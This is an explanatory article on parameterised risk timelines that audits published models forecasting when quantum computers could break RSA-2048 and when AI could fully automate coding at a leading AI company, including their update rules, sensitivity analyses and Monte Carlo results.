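# Updating risk timelines as milestones arrive: parameterised scenario models, their revision rules and how to audit them

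## What is a parameterised risk timeline, and what does updating it mean?

A parameterised risk timeline is an estimate of when some capability or threat will arrive, computed from a short list of named quantities, such as how good the technology is now, how good it must become and how fast it improves. Anyone who disagrees with a value can change it and rerun the calculation. Researchers have built such timelines for a quantum computer able to break widely used encryption, and for AI systems able to take over all the programming at a leading AI company.

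Preparation takes years, so the people who use these timelines have to act before the event, without knowing when it will happen. Evidence about the date arrives gradually, perhaps as a better chip, a theoretical attack that needs fewer resources, or a missed roadmap target. With a model built from named quantities, a planner can update the quantity that each piece of evidence concerns and recompute the timeline.

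### The two cases

RSA is a method of public-key encryption, in which anyone may know the key that locks a message but only the recipient holds the key that opens it. Its security rests on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product takes ordinary computers impractically long. In RSA-2048, the product has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that can factor such numbers efficiently on a large enough quantum computer, a machine that computes with quantum-mechanical units called qubits. Mosca (2015) explains in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* that longer keys will not protect RSA from this attack, so its users have to replace it. Specialists call a machine that can break today's public-key encryption a cryptographically relevant quantum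 computer, or CRQC.

A physical qubit is a single piece of hardware that is prone to errors. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit that engineers build from many physical qubits, often hundreds or more. The qubit count for the same RSA-2048-breaking design can therefore be about 1,400 if it counts logical qubits, or just under a million if it counts physical ones.

The AI case uses a different measure, the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates for individual models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The event in question is the Automated Coder (AC), a milestone that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined as an AI that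 can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. At that point, the company running the project would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

### Three instruments

A parameterised scenario model computes a date from stated assumptions. Its inputs are parameters, and each should have an anchor, meaning the published measurement, roadmap or estimate from which the modeller took the value. Its output is a crossover date, when modelled capability first reaches the level the threat requires, or a spread of such dates if the modeller enters ranges. Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*, built one for RSA-2048 from four lines of engineering progress. (All of them have some affiliation with EnQuanta, which sells quantum-resistant encryption products.)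 The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) computes dates for the Automated Coder and later milestones. Anchoring is often partial. The AI Futures Project, for example, states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

An expert survey, or expert elicitation, collects judgements by a fixed procedure. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) describes a survey in which specialists picked a likelihood range for the arrival of a CRQC within each of several periods, from 5 to 30 years. The average likelihood for the next ten years was about 19% on a cautious reading of the answers and about 34% using the upper ends of the ranges. The survey produces a probability for each period, but mostly does not record how a given expert reached 30% rather than 10%, which makes it hard to trace a change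 between editions to any one quantity.

A resource estimate is a calculation of how much of a specified kind of hardware a task would need, and for how long. It doesn't include a date. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) calculated that factoring an RSA-2048 number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours, assuming a flat grid of qubits, each linked to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations and an error-correction cycle of one microsecond. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) cut the qubit count about twentyfold, with a design that uses 1,399 logical qubits and about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates (elementary operations on three qubits). Scenario models aim to estimate when someone will build such a machine, and they usually take the hardware threshold from a resource estimate.

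### A date from one line of algebra

Suppose a quantity grows by a constant proportion each year. If it stands at Q₀ in year t₀ and grows at rate r, its value in year t is Q₀ · e^(r(t − t₀)). Let F be the required factor, the number of times larger the quantity must become before the threat is feasible. The crossover date T is the year in which e^(r(T − t₀)) equals F, and taking logarithms gives

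T = t₀ + ln(F) / r

The rate r is in e-folds a year, where one e-fold is a multiplication by about 2.72. Grover and colleagues use this formula for the number of logical qubits, with F of about 1,000 and r of 1.1, which means that the count triples every year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, and dividing that by 1.1 gives 6.3 years. Counting from 2026, the crossover falls in 2032.

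The same line gives a crude date for the Automated Coder. Here F is the time horizon that full automation of coding would require, divided by the horizon of today's best model, and r is the growth rate of the horizon. AI Futures Project starts from this calculation and adds factors it omits, for instance that AI may speed up AI research and that growth in computing power may slow. F is the weakest input, because somebody has to guess which time horizon is long enough, whereas the target for RSA-2048 comes from an engineering calculation that others can check.

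The date can move for four different reasons. The table varies one thing at a time, starting from the 1,000-fold example.

| What changed | New setting | Years to crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F = 1,000, r = 1.1 | 6.3 |
| The start | Today's count is twice what the modeller thought | 5.6 |
| The target | The attack needs 4.4 times fewer logical qubits | 4.9 |
| The rate | r = 0.55 | 12.6 |
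| The model's form | Each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before | 10.0 |
| The model's form | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 4.1 |

The 4.4-fold change of target in the table is realistic. Gidney and Ekerå's published formula gives roughly 6,200 logical qubits for a 2,048-bit number, and six years later the figure was about 1,400. Another advance that large would bring the date forward by only about 16 months, because F enters the formula for the date through its logarithm, while the rate, r, is a plain divisor. Halving the target saves about seven and a half months, but halving the rate adds more than six years. Newspapers tend to report the qubit counts, but the date depends mostly on r, which in a young technology is based on a few years of data or on a company's roadmap.

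The form of the model is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear among the numbers. The last two rows of the table have the same start, target and present-day rate as the first, so all three curves would fit the same observations for a while, yet they reach the target as much as six years apart. Published AI models have this problem on a larger scale. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could shift the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

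### What counts as an update

Updating a timeline means changing one or more of these inputs in response to an observation and recomputing the date. Forecasters call this recalibration. A milestone is an observable event or measurement that bears on a parameter. Recalibration works best when the modeller has named the milestones in advance and has written down an update rule stating which parameter each milestone changes and by how much.

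The 1,000-fold example shows why the rule matters. Suppose the logical-qubit count triples in a year. The required factor falls from 1,000 to 333 and the remaining wait is 5.3 years, so the date is still 2032. This progress should not move the date, because the model already included it.

Now suppose the count only doubled. The required factor is then 500. A modeller who treats the shortfall as one unusually slow year keeps r at 1.1, and the crossover comes about four months later than before. A modeller who concludes that doubling is the true pace lowers r to 0.69, and the crossover moves to the end of 2035, nearly four years later than before. Both have correctly done the arithmetic from the same measurement. Without a rule fixed beforehand, either can choose the interpretation that gives a date they already preferred.

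*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, advises governments to choose concrete triggers for reassessment. For example, once AI systems can complete multiweek software engineering projects on their own, the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revision.

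### Scenario or forecast

The date of 2032 follows if logical qubits triple every year and the target stays where it is, but that doesn't mean anyone expects 2032. Climate science has terms for this distinction that also work for risk timelines. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the United Nations climate panel, describes a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future that "is not a forecast". A projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) adds that projections, unlike scenarios, may carry probabilities.

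*Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a framework for moving corporate networks to new encryption, contains scenarios in this strict sense. Its users work out their position for a CRQC arriving in 5, 10 and 15 years, values described there as "planning scenarios rather than predictions". Grover and colleagues call their model scenario-based, but once they enter ranges for the parameters, the output is a probability that the machine arrives before a given year. In the climate panel's terms, that is a projection. The probability reflects how often the formula gives a date before that year, given the ranges they chose, and leaves out the chance that the formula is wrong.

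The AI Futures Project deals with that last problem by publishing both the model's output and the forecaster's own forecast. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, ran the model with his own parameter values and got a median of late 2030, but his personal forecast was mid-2032. He added the extra time mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, and because it might understate how far a shortage of training data would slow progress.

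This makes updating messier than redoing the algebra. If the qubit count doubles instead of tripling, the tripling scenario has failed and a planner can drop it. A forecast has to be revised instead, and part of it may lie outside the model. Even if new data changed every parameter in Lifland's run, he would still have to judge whether a year and a half remains the right allowance for undiscovered mistakes.

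One response is to care less about the distinction. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, arguing that defence planners prepare for contingencies before agreeing on how likely they are. That seems right for deciding what to prepare for, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend or by when, which requires probabilities.

### From a date to a probability

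Michele Mosca, a quantum-computing researcher who also runs a quantum-security company, put the planner's problem as an inequality in a 2013 talk. Let X be the number of years for which data must stay secret, Y the years needed to migrate to new encryption, and Z the years until a CRQC exists. There is a problem if

X + Y > Z

The two periods are added together because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a machine can decrypt it, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A message sent on the last day of the migration, Y years from now, must stay secret for X more years. In Mosca's example, an organisation needs five years of confidentiality and the threat is 15 years away, so it has to finish migrating in under ten years.

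An organisation can find out its own X and Y, but Z is unknown, and advice based on a single value of Z can reverse if that value changes. For example, a company that needs five years of secrecy and five years to migrate needs ten years in all. It is safe with five years to spare if Z is 15, but already late if Z is 6.3, as in the one-line model. Neither result shows how likely the company is to be late.

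A timeline that gives the probability of arrival by each year lets a company look up the risk over the period that matters to it. If a company needs five years to migrate to new encryption and its data must stay secret for another five, its risk is the chance that a quantum computer able to break its current encryption arrives within ten years. It can read that figure from a survey or a model run. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* drew on answers from 26 experts, and a summary by quantum.security gives the ten-year probability as 28% to 49%. A company with the same migration time whose data must stay secret for 20 years would look up the 25-year figure instead. A single median date would not be enough for either company, because two forecasts with the same median can differ widely in the probability they give for the next ten years.

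*GAUGE* (2026), a mathematical framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats the decision to migrate as a threshold, with migration justified once the probability of arrival is high enough, given the cost of migrating and the lifetime of the data. If the arrival date were certain, the threshold would reduce to Mosca's inequality. Grover and colleagues hold that any nonzero probability of arrival inside the secrecy period is enough. That bar is too low, because almost any forecast puts some probability on an early arrival, so the parameters would hardly matter and nobody would need the model. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison of four families of migration models, which found that their advice diverged because of three modelling choices, including how they represented the arrival.

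Official deadlines also contain a probability judgement, though it is usually unstated. *GAUGE* uses the example of 2035, the date by which the US standards agency NIST plans to end the use of vulnerable public-key encryption. With a three-year migration window, a file that must stay secret for ten years is exposed if a CRQC arrives by about 2048. Anyone who considers 2035 soon enough for such files has accepted the chance of that happening, whether or not they have estimated it.

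## How does a model turn quantum-computing milestones into a date for broken encryption?

The one-line formula tracks only one quantity, but a quantum computer has to improve in several ways before it can factor an RSA-2048 number. Extra qubits are no use if they make too many errors, or if the electronics that track the errors can't keep up. Grover and colleagues therefore apply the formula separately to four lines of engineering progress and take the latest of the four dates.

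Their paper is a preprint dated 23 July 2026 and revised on 7 September. All five authors are linked to EnQuanta, two as employees and two as consultants. They recommend systems that let an organisation swap one encryption method for another. EnQuanta sells such systems, so it would benefit from an early date. The paper is still a useful case because it contains the equations, values and ranges.

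### Four channels

Grover and colleagues call each line of progress a channel. The channels include the number of logical qubits, gate fidelity, code efficiency and decoder latency. Gate fidelity is how rarely an operation on a pair of qubits goes wrong. Code efficiency concerns how many physical qubits an error-correcting code uses for each logical qubit. Decoder latency is how long an ordinary computer takes to work out, from a stream of measurements, which errors have just occurred.

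For each channel, the wait in years is

τ = ln(F) / (A · r)

F and r mean the same as before. The acceleration factor, A, multiplies the baseline rate to allow for help from AI, and A = 1 means no help. The machine needs every channel to reach its target, so the crossover date is 2026 plus the longest wait of any channel. The channel with that wait is the binding channel.

| Channel | F | r | Years at A = 1 | Date at A = 1 | Range of A |
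|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical-qubit count | about 1,000 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 2032 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Gate fidelity | about 3 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2029 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Code efficiency | about 3 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2029 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Decoder latency | about 60 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 2030 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Milestones enter the calculation through F and r. For example, Google has reported a decoder delay of about 60 microseconds on one of its processors. Grover and colleagues set the target at about one microsecond, so F for that channel is 60.

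The rate for the binding channel, r, comes from IBM's roadmap, which runs from about one logical qubit today to about 2,000 by 2033. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, which over seven years gives a rate of 1.1 a year. The attack needs only about 1,400 logical qubits, so the crossover comes slightly before 2033. The no-acceleration date of 2032 is therefore roughly what follows if IBM delivers on schedule. If the 2,000 qubits arrived in 2036 instead, r would fall to 0.76 and the crossover would move to 2035.

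IBM doesn't plan to grow at a constant rate, though. It aims for about 200 logical qubits by 2029, whereas a constant 1.1 rate gives only 27. IBM could therefore be exactly on schedule in 2029 and still look more than seven times ahead of the model's curve. Grover and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are averages and expect the steep early growth to slow.

The other channels appear to finish well before the logical-qubit channel, but that partly depends on how the paper interprets its anchors. For code efficiency, it cites room for a roughly tenfold improvement from newer codes known as qLDPC codes, but sets the required factor, F, at only 3 without explaining why. With F = 10, that channel would take 5.8 years and finish in late 2031, only about six months before the logical-qubit channel.

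### Adding help from AI

To get earlier dates, Grover and colleagues apply the range of acceleration factors to the binding channel. For the logical-qubit count,

- A = 1.0 gives 6.9 / 1.1 = 6.3 years, or 2032
- A = 1.3 gives 6.9 / 1.43 = 4.8 years, or about 2031
- A = 2.0 gives 6.9 / 2.2 = 3.1 years, or about 2029.

They report all three as crossover dates. The last is wrong if only the logical-qubit channel speeds up, because the decoder channel still needs 4.1 years, which makes it the slowest and puts the date at about 2030. The maximum across channels has to be recalculated each time a parameter changes. Here, the decoder sets the date once A for the qubit count exceeds about 1.53, and further acceleration in qubits does not change it.

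The date returns to 2029 if decoders also improve about 1.3 times as fast as their baseline, which is the central value Grover and colleagues chose for the decoder channel. Their model can therefore produce 2029, but only with two separate accelerations.

The evidence for the acceleration factors is thin. The paper cites a neural-network decoder that made about 30% fewer errors than the best decoder fast enough to run in real time. But the factor for code efficiency, whose central value is 1.4, multiplies a yearly rate. A one-off gain in accuracy doesn't show that error rates will keep falling 1.4 times as fast.

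The paper also states that A should stay at 1 wherever nobody has measured a speedup from machine learning, and it acknowledges that the qubit count is the channel with the least direct evidence of such a speedup. Applied strictly, the rule would keep A at 1 for the qubit count, and the date would remain 2032 however good AI became at designing decoders. The paper responds that better codes and decoders can reduce the number of qubits required, which would lower F. That is plausible, but it would change the target, which the range for A doesn't measure.

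### The model behind the curves

The paper's charts of rising risk come from a different calculation, which Grover and colleagues call the capability model. It adds up progress from hardware and software and converts the total into a reduction in the time an attack takes:

C = α · H + β · S

C is measured in powers of ten, so C = 2 means the attack runs 100 times faster than at the start. H is a hardware driver and S is a software driver. The couplings α and β are weights that determine how much each driver helps against a particular encryption method. For RSA-2048, α is 0.92.

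Every method starts with a notional attack time of 10¹⁰ seconds, about 300 years. An attack counts as feasible when the time falls to one month, about 2.6 million (10^6.415) seconds. The exponents differ by 10 − 6.415 = 3.585, so the attack becomes feasible when C reaches 3.585.

The run without advanced AI can be checked by hand. In that run β is zero, so only hardware counts, and H has to reach 3.585 / 0.92 = 3.897. The hardware driver gains 0.34 in the first year, and each later gain is 20% larger than the one before. Its total is 3.38 after six years and 4.39 after seven, so it passes 3.897 about halfway through the seventh year. More exactly,

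0.34 · (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2 = 3.897

1.2ⁿ = 3.292

n = ln(3.292) / ln(1.2) = 6.54

Adding 6.54 years to 2026 gives 2032.5, the published figure.

The paper describes the starting value of 300 years as a common visual baseline for all the encryption methods. It is not an estimate of how long an attack would take today, but it still affects the crossover date. If the scale started at 10¹¹ seconds, the RSA-2048 crossover would be 2033.5.

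The charts show "modelled feasibility" as a percentage, calculated by passing a method's distance from the one-month line through an S-shaped curve. A method exactly on the line scores 50%, so RSA-2048 crosses 50% in 2032.5 because its modelled attack time reaches one month then. This doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that a machine capable of the attack will exist by that date.

Most of the software driver takes effect at an assumed date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level. The paper sets this date at 2028, citing public statements by AI company leaders, and acknowledges that they are interested parties. After that date, the software gains compound at 10%, 17% or 30% a year in the low, moderate and high scenarios, bringing the RSA-2048 crossover forward from 2032.5 to 2031.4, 2030.5 and 2029.9 respectively. The text places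 AGI at the end of 2028, but the equation uses the number 2028, which on a decimal calendar is the start of the year. If the model uses that calendar, the software gains begin a year earlier than the text describes.

The capability model's date of 2032.5 is close to the channel model's 2032.3, but this isn't independent support for the date, because the two models, in the paper's words, "are calibrated to agree". In the channel model, logical qubits grow at a constant rate, which is an average over a roadmap on which growth slows down. In the capability model, hardware progress speeds up, cutting the attack time on RSA-2048 by a factor of about 2 in the first year and nearly 9 in the seventh. So although the models agree on 2032, their predictions for 2029 could be far apart, which matters to anyone checking them against a real machine that year.

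### Where the 95% comes from

Grover and colleagues test the capability model by changing one input at a time. Delaying AGI from 2028 to 2030 leaves the hardware-only RSA-2048 date at 2032.5, because that run contains no AGI. A case they call a hardware stall moves the date to 2035.3. They also try wider ranges, such as halving a coupling or raising it by half, and no single change moves either of their two test dates by more than about 3.6 years.

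The stall is mild, because each year's hardware gain in that run is still 5% larger than the last. If the yearly gains stayed the same, the crossover would be 2037.5. If each were 10% smaller than the one before, the hardware total would level off at 3.4, below the required 3.897, and the model would never produce a date.

Testing one input at a time also doesn't show what happens when several inputs are wrong together. A Monte Carlo simulation tests this by running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges. The simulation uses 40,000 draws for each encryption method and scenario it covers. In the hardware-only RSA-2048 case, the median result is 2033.0, 80% of results fall between 2031.8 and 2034.5, and about 95% fall by 2035.

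It would be a mistake to read this as a 95% chance that someone will be able to break RSA-2048 by 2035. Three inputs matter in the hardware-only case, and the authors chose a range for each:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048's hardware coupling | 0.92 | 25% either side |
| Hardware gain in the first year | 0.34 | 25% either side |
| Yearly growth in that gain | 20% | 10% to 25% |

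These ranges restrict every simulated date to between 2030.7, when all three inputs take their most favourable values, and 2037.7, when all three take their least favourable. The model would therefore give a 100% chance by 2038 however many times anyone ran it.

Of the three inputs, the yearly growth in the hardware gain matters most. With the other two at their central values, the crossover falls after 2035 if that growth is below about 6%. The simulation only includes growth of 10% or more, which rules out steady or slowing hardware progress. The 95% therefore doesn't reflect the view of someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of steady progress.

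Grover and colleagues acknowledge that the Monte Carlo "adds no evidence", that different ranges would give different curves, and that they chose the couplings rather than measuring them. The simulation is useful for showing how uncertainties combine if a reader accepts the ranges. But the paper also recommends using such probabilities in Mosca's inequality, where a planner would have to treat the 95% as the actual probability of the event.

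### Dates for the replacement encryption

The same model also gives dates for breaking post-quantum cryptography, the encryption methods meant to replace RSA because they should resist quantum computers. NIST published its first standards for these methods in August 2024. Estimating when they will be broken requires a different kind of assumption, and Grover and colleagues sort their claims into three tiers of evidence.

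RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used public-key methods, are in the mechanism-backed tier. Shor's algorithm can break both on a large enough quantum computer, so the open question is when someone will build one. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, are in the contingency-backed tier. Both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody knows of an efficient quantum attack on these problems, so a break in the 2030s would require a weakness that no one has discovered yet. The signature method SLH-DSA and the cipher AES-256 are in the hypothesis-only tier, and the main results no longer include dates for them.

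| Scenario | RSA-2048 | ML-KEM-1024 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 2032.5 | none by 2046 | none by 2046 |
| Low | 2031.4 | 2045.9 | none by 2046 |
| Moderate | 2030.5 | 2035.0 | 2035.9 |
| High | 2029.9 | 2032.3 | 2032.9 |

The table has dates for ML-KEM because the authors set its software coupling to 0.95 in the moderate scenario and 1.45 in the high one. No measurement supports those values, so the gap of about two and a half years between RSA and ML-KEM in the bottom row is not a reliable forecast. In a side calculation, the authors gave AES-256 a small software coupling of 0.21 and calculated that it would be broken in 2038.6, although no such attack is known. They have also withdrawn the dates of about 2036 and 2041 that earlier drafts gave for SLH-DSA.

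They argue that the order in which the methods are broken is a result of the model, not an input, because ML-KEM's coupling in the high scenario would have to be about three times larger before ML-KEM was broken ahead of RSA. This shows that small changes to the couplings don't reverse the order, but not that the order comes from anything other than the couplings, which they say they chose so that hardware alone would threaten only RSA.

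A separate calculation in the paper is more informative because it shows how large the undiscovered weakness would have to be. The best known attacks on lattice encryption work on blocks of a certain size, and the number of operations they need grows exponentially with that size. For ML-KEM-1024 the block size is about 877, so a quantum attack needs about 2^(0.265 × 877), or 2^232, operations.

Grover and colleagues assume that an attacker could afford 2^80 operations in 2033. This is already generous, as it has the attacker's capacity doubling every three months. Let ρ be the fraction by which some new discovery shrinks the effective block size. The attack becomes affordable when

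0.265 × 877 × (1 − ρ) ≤ 80

This requires ρ to be at least 0.66, meaning someone would have to find a way to shrink the problem by about two-thirds. For ML-KEM-768, the version that major browsers use by default, the figure is 0.52. For ML-DSA-44 it is only 0.17, with a budget of 2^92 operations in 2036. No known method achieves any reduction against the standard schemes.

Gradual improvement in attacks would not be enough to break ML-KEM. Between 2015 and 2023, researchers reduced the constant in the exponent from 0.265 to about 0.256, and the authors treat 0.2075 as the floor for this family of attacks. Reaching the floor by 2033 would take about seven times the historical pace, and even at the floor an attack on ML-KEM-1024 would need 2^182 operations. The table's dates for ML-KEM therefore depend on someone discovering a large structural weakness, to which the model assigns no probability.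 Planners can use the dates to consider how quickly an organisation could replace ML-KEM if it failed, but not to estimate how likely it is to fail.

### Project Eleven's model

Project Eleven's *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains* (2026), published in May, contains a simpler model with a wider spread of dates. The company sells post-quantum tools for blockchains such as Bitcoin, so it also benefits if customers take the threat seriously. Its baseline date is 2033, with an optimistic scenario of 2030 and a pessimistic one of 2042. ("Optimistic" here means fast progress in quantum computing.)

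The model runs forward year by year until a machine meets three conditions. It must have enough logical qubits to hold the calculation, it must be able to perform enough operations before an error ruins the result, and it must finish within 100 days. Project Eleven gives these inputs for the three scenarios:

| Yearly change from 2026 | Pessimistic | Baseline | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits, from 3,000 | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 3 |
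| Quality of two-qubit operations | +5% | +10% | +15% |
| Error-correction efficiency | +2% | +5% | +8% |
| Control systems | +2% | +5% | +8% |
| What the algorithm requires | no change | −2.5% | −5% |
| Resulting date | 2042 | 2033 | 2030 |

In the company's sensitivity analysis, the number and quality of physical qubits affect the date most. Compounding the qubit growth gives about 2 million physical qubits in the final year of the pessimistic scenario, 384,000 in the baseline and 243,000 in the optimistic scenario. The other yearly rates can't account for the eightfold difference between the pessimistic and optimistic scenarios, because smaller improvements over 16 years add up to about as much as larger ones over four. The starting assumptions must differ too, and the model's appendix lists different values for different scenarios.

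The starting assumption furthest from experiment is the suppression factor, the factor by which the logical error rate falls with each increase in the size of the error-correcting code. Project Eleven puts the measured value at around 2 but starts its model with values of 5 to 10. The company says it fixed the required error rate at 10⁻¹⁵ and then calculated the code size needed to reach it. This made the codes far too large, so it raised the suppression factor to compensate.

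A Google result that Grover and colleagues cite gives a rough idea of the size of this adjustment. The processor had a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle at code distance 7 (distance is the usual measure of a code's size), and the rate fell by a factor of 2.14, called the suppression factor, each time the distance increased by two. With that factor, reaching an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ takes a distance of about 81, or roughly 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. A suppression factor of 5 reduces this to about 3,700 physical qubits, and a factor of 10 to about 2,200. Real suppression factors should rise as physical qubits improve, but the model assumes the higher values from the start.

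Marin Ivezic, in *Project Eleven Publishes 110-Page Quantum Threat Report for Blockchains* (2026), argues that this limits how far readers can rely on the specific years. Ivezic runs a quantum consultancy, reviewed the report before publication at Project Eleven's request and praises most of it. He also notes that the model's target is RSA-2048, whereas blockchains mainly rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which probably takes a smaller machine to break. Grover and colleagues' RSA date has a similar limitation. TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections, uses RSA only to prove identity and uses elliptic-curve methods to agree keys. An attacker who could break only RSA could impersonate a website but couldn't decrypt TLS 1.3 traffic recorded years before.

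Project Eleven's three dates have no probabilities attached because it has not yet run a full Monte Carlo simulation, which it lists as future work. It still concludes from the model, an expert survey and company roadmaps that a code-breaking machine is "highly likely" within the next decade. Its pessimistic scenario takes 16 years, and the report includes no calculation of how unlikely that scenario is. In its press release, Project Eleven invites readers to generate forecasts from their own assumptions.

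The report, Project Eleven's summary and the press release all give a baseline of 2033 and a range from 2030 to 2042. Quantum Zeitgeist's article *Q-Day Baseline Scenario in 2033 Says Project Eleven* has the right year in its headline, but its text gives a baseline of 2038 and a range from 2031 to 2045, without explaining the difference. A single typing error is unlikely because all three dates differ. The writer may have worked from an earlier version of the announcement, but that is a guess.

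Project Eleven's baseline of 2033 is close to Grover and colleagues' 2032 date, which assumes no help from AI. The two models are not independent, however, because both take their target from the same 2025 resource estimate for RSA-2048. Their growth rates also differ more than the dates suggest. Project Eleven treats a yearly tripling of physical qubits as optimistic, while Grover and colleagues use a yearly tripling of logical qubits as their baseline. These assumptions are compatible only if the efficiency of error correction improves quickly enough for the number of logical qubits to grow faster than the number of physical ones.

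## How do AI timeline models turn trends into a date for automated coding?

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, forecasters pick a measurable trend in AI and guess what level of it would be enough to replace a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project has used three trends: the time horizon, the speedup that programmers get from AI, and the revenue of the leading AI company.

### The April 2025 model

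The group's first model, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes people at nearly everything during 2027. The model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a harder target than the Automated Coder. To meet it, the company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

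Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. In one, time-horizon extension, they started from the 15-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an 80% success rate. They projected that the horizon would double about every 4.5 months until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the necessary length at ten working years and Jurkovic at six weeks. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

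The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has timed human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and expected AI to match the best humans on these tasks in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for company-specific skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had missed. These add up to 42.5 months, which the model then shortens because AI would be speeding up the research by then.

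Lifland's median was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second, which he trusted more. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch applied the second method with their own estimates and got a median of 2032.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explained that the scenario's date roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. Neither method produced that date. Moving it later would have meant a lot of rewriting, and the timelines forecast mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

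### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The model that replaced it in December 2025 forecasts when AIs will reach the Automated Coder milestone. The AI Futures Project needed an exact definition of this milestone to run a simulation. AIs meet it if, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, they would do as much coding as its present-day programmers would without any AI.

The inputs are forecasts of the leading company's computing power and research staff. Both are growing quickly, but the forecasters expect growth to slow as the company runs into limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment. Since August 2026 they have stated that their dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

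The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI, multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If a company uses 2.6 times as much computation each year and its software makes each unit go five times as far, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. (Those two rates come from METR's simpler model, described below.)

The next step is to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Suppose today's best horizon is five hours and doubles every four months. Lifland requires a horizon of 125 years for the Automated Coder, as the AI Futures Project confirmed to a reader. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 250,000 hours. Reaching it would take 15.6 doublings, or 5.2 years. Effective compute growing 13-fold a year would rise about 600,000-fold in that time.

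The simulation then uses the 600,000-fold requirement instead of the 5.2 years. If training computation grew only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year and the wait would be 6.6 years. If AI assistance raised the yearly software gain from fivefold to tenfold, the wait would be 4.1 years. Extrapolating the horizon by calendar time alone would miss both effects.

In the model, AI speeds up its own development through a feedback loop. When AIs can do some of the coding, the company can run more experiments and find software improvements sooner. This raises effective compute, and the better AIs that result can do more of the coding. Three assumptions weaken the loop. A hundredfold increase in the number of coders makes coding only about ten times faster, because programmers working in parallel get in one another's way. Experiments also need computing power, which AI programmers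 can't supply, and software improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The original April 2025 model did not properly account for this last effect, so an AI that doubled the speed of software research would have kept doubling it indefinitely.

Forecasters can also count AI's help twice, because the horizon trend they observe today already includes some of it. The December version treated current progress as if people had made it alone, then added AI's contribution to future progress. The AI Futures Project corrected this in August 2026, noting that the old approximation would by then have made the dates too early.

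The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, as in Grover and colleagues' model. The AI Futures Project links some of the random draws, so that when coding ability improves quickly in a run, "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, tends to improve quickly too. Research taste matters most in the model's later stages, from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

The spread of dates is far wider than in the RSA-2048 simulation. In Lifland's December run, one simulation in ten reached the Automated Coder only after 2062. His own forecast was wider still, with a 10% chance of reaching it by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of reaching it only after 2085.

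### Why the shape of the horizon trend matters so much

A horizon that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential. In the April 2025 model, Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and the remaining 10% to growth in which each doubling takes longer than the one before. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

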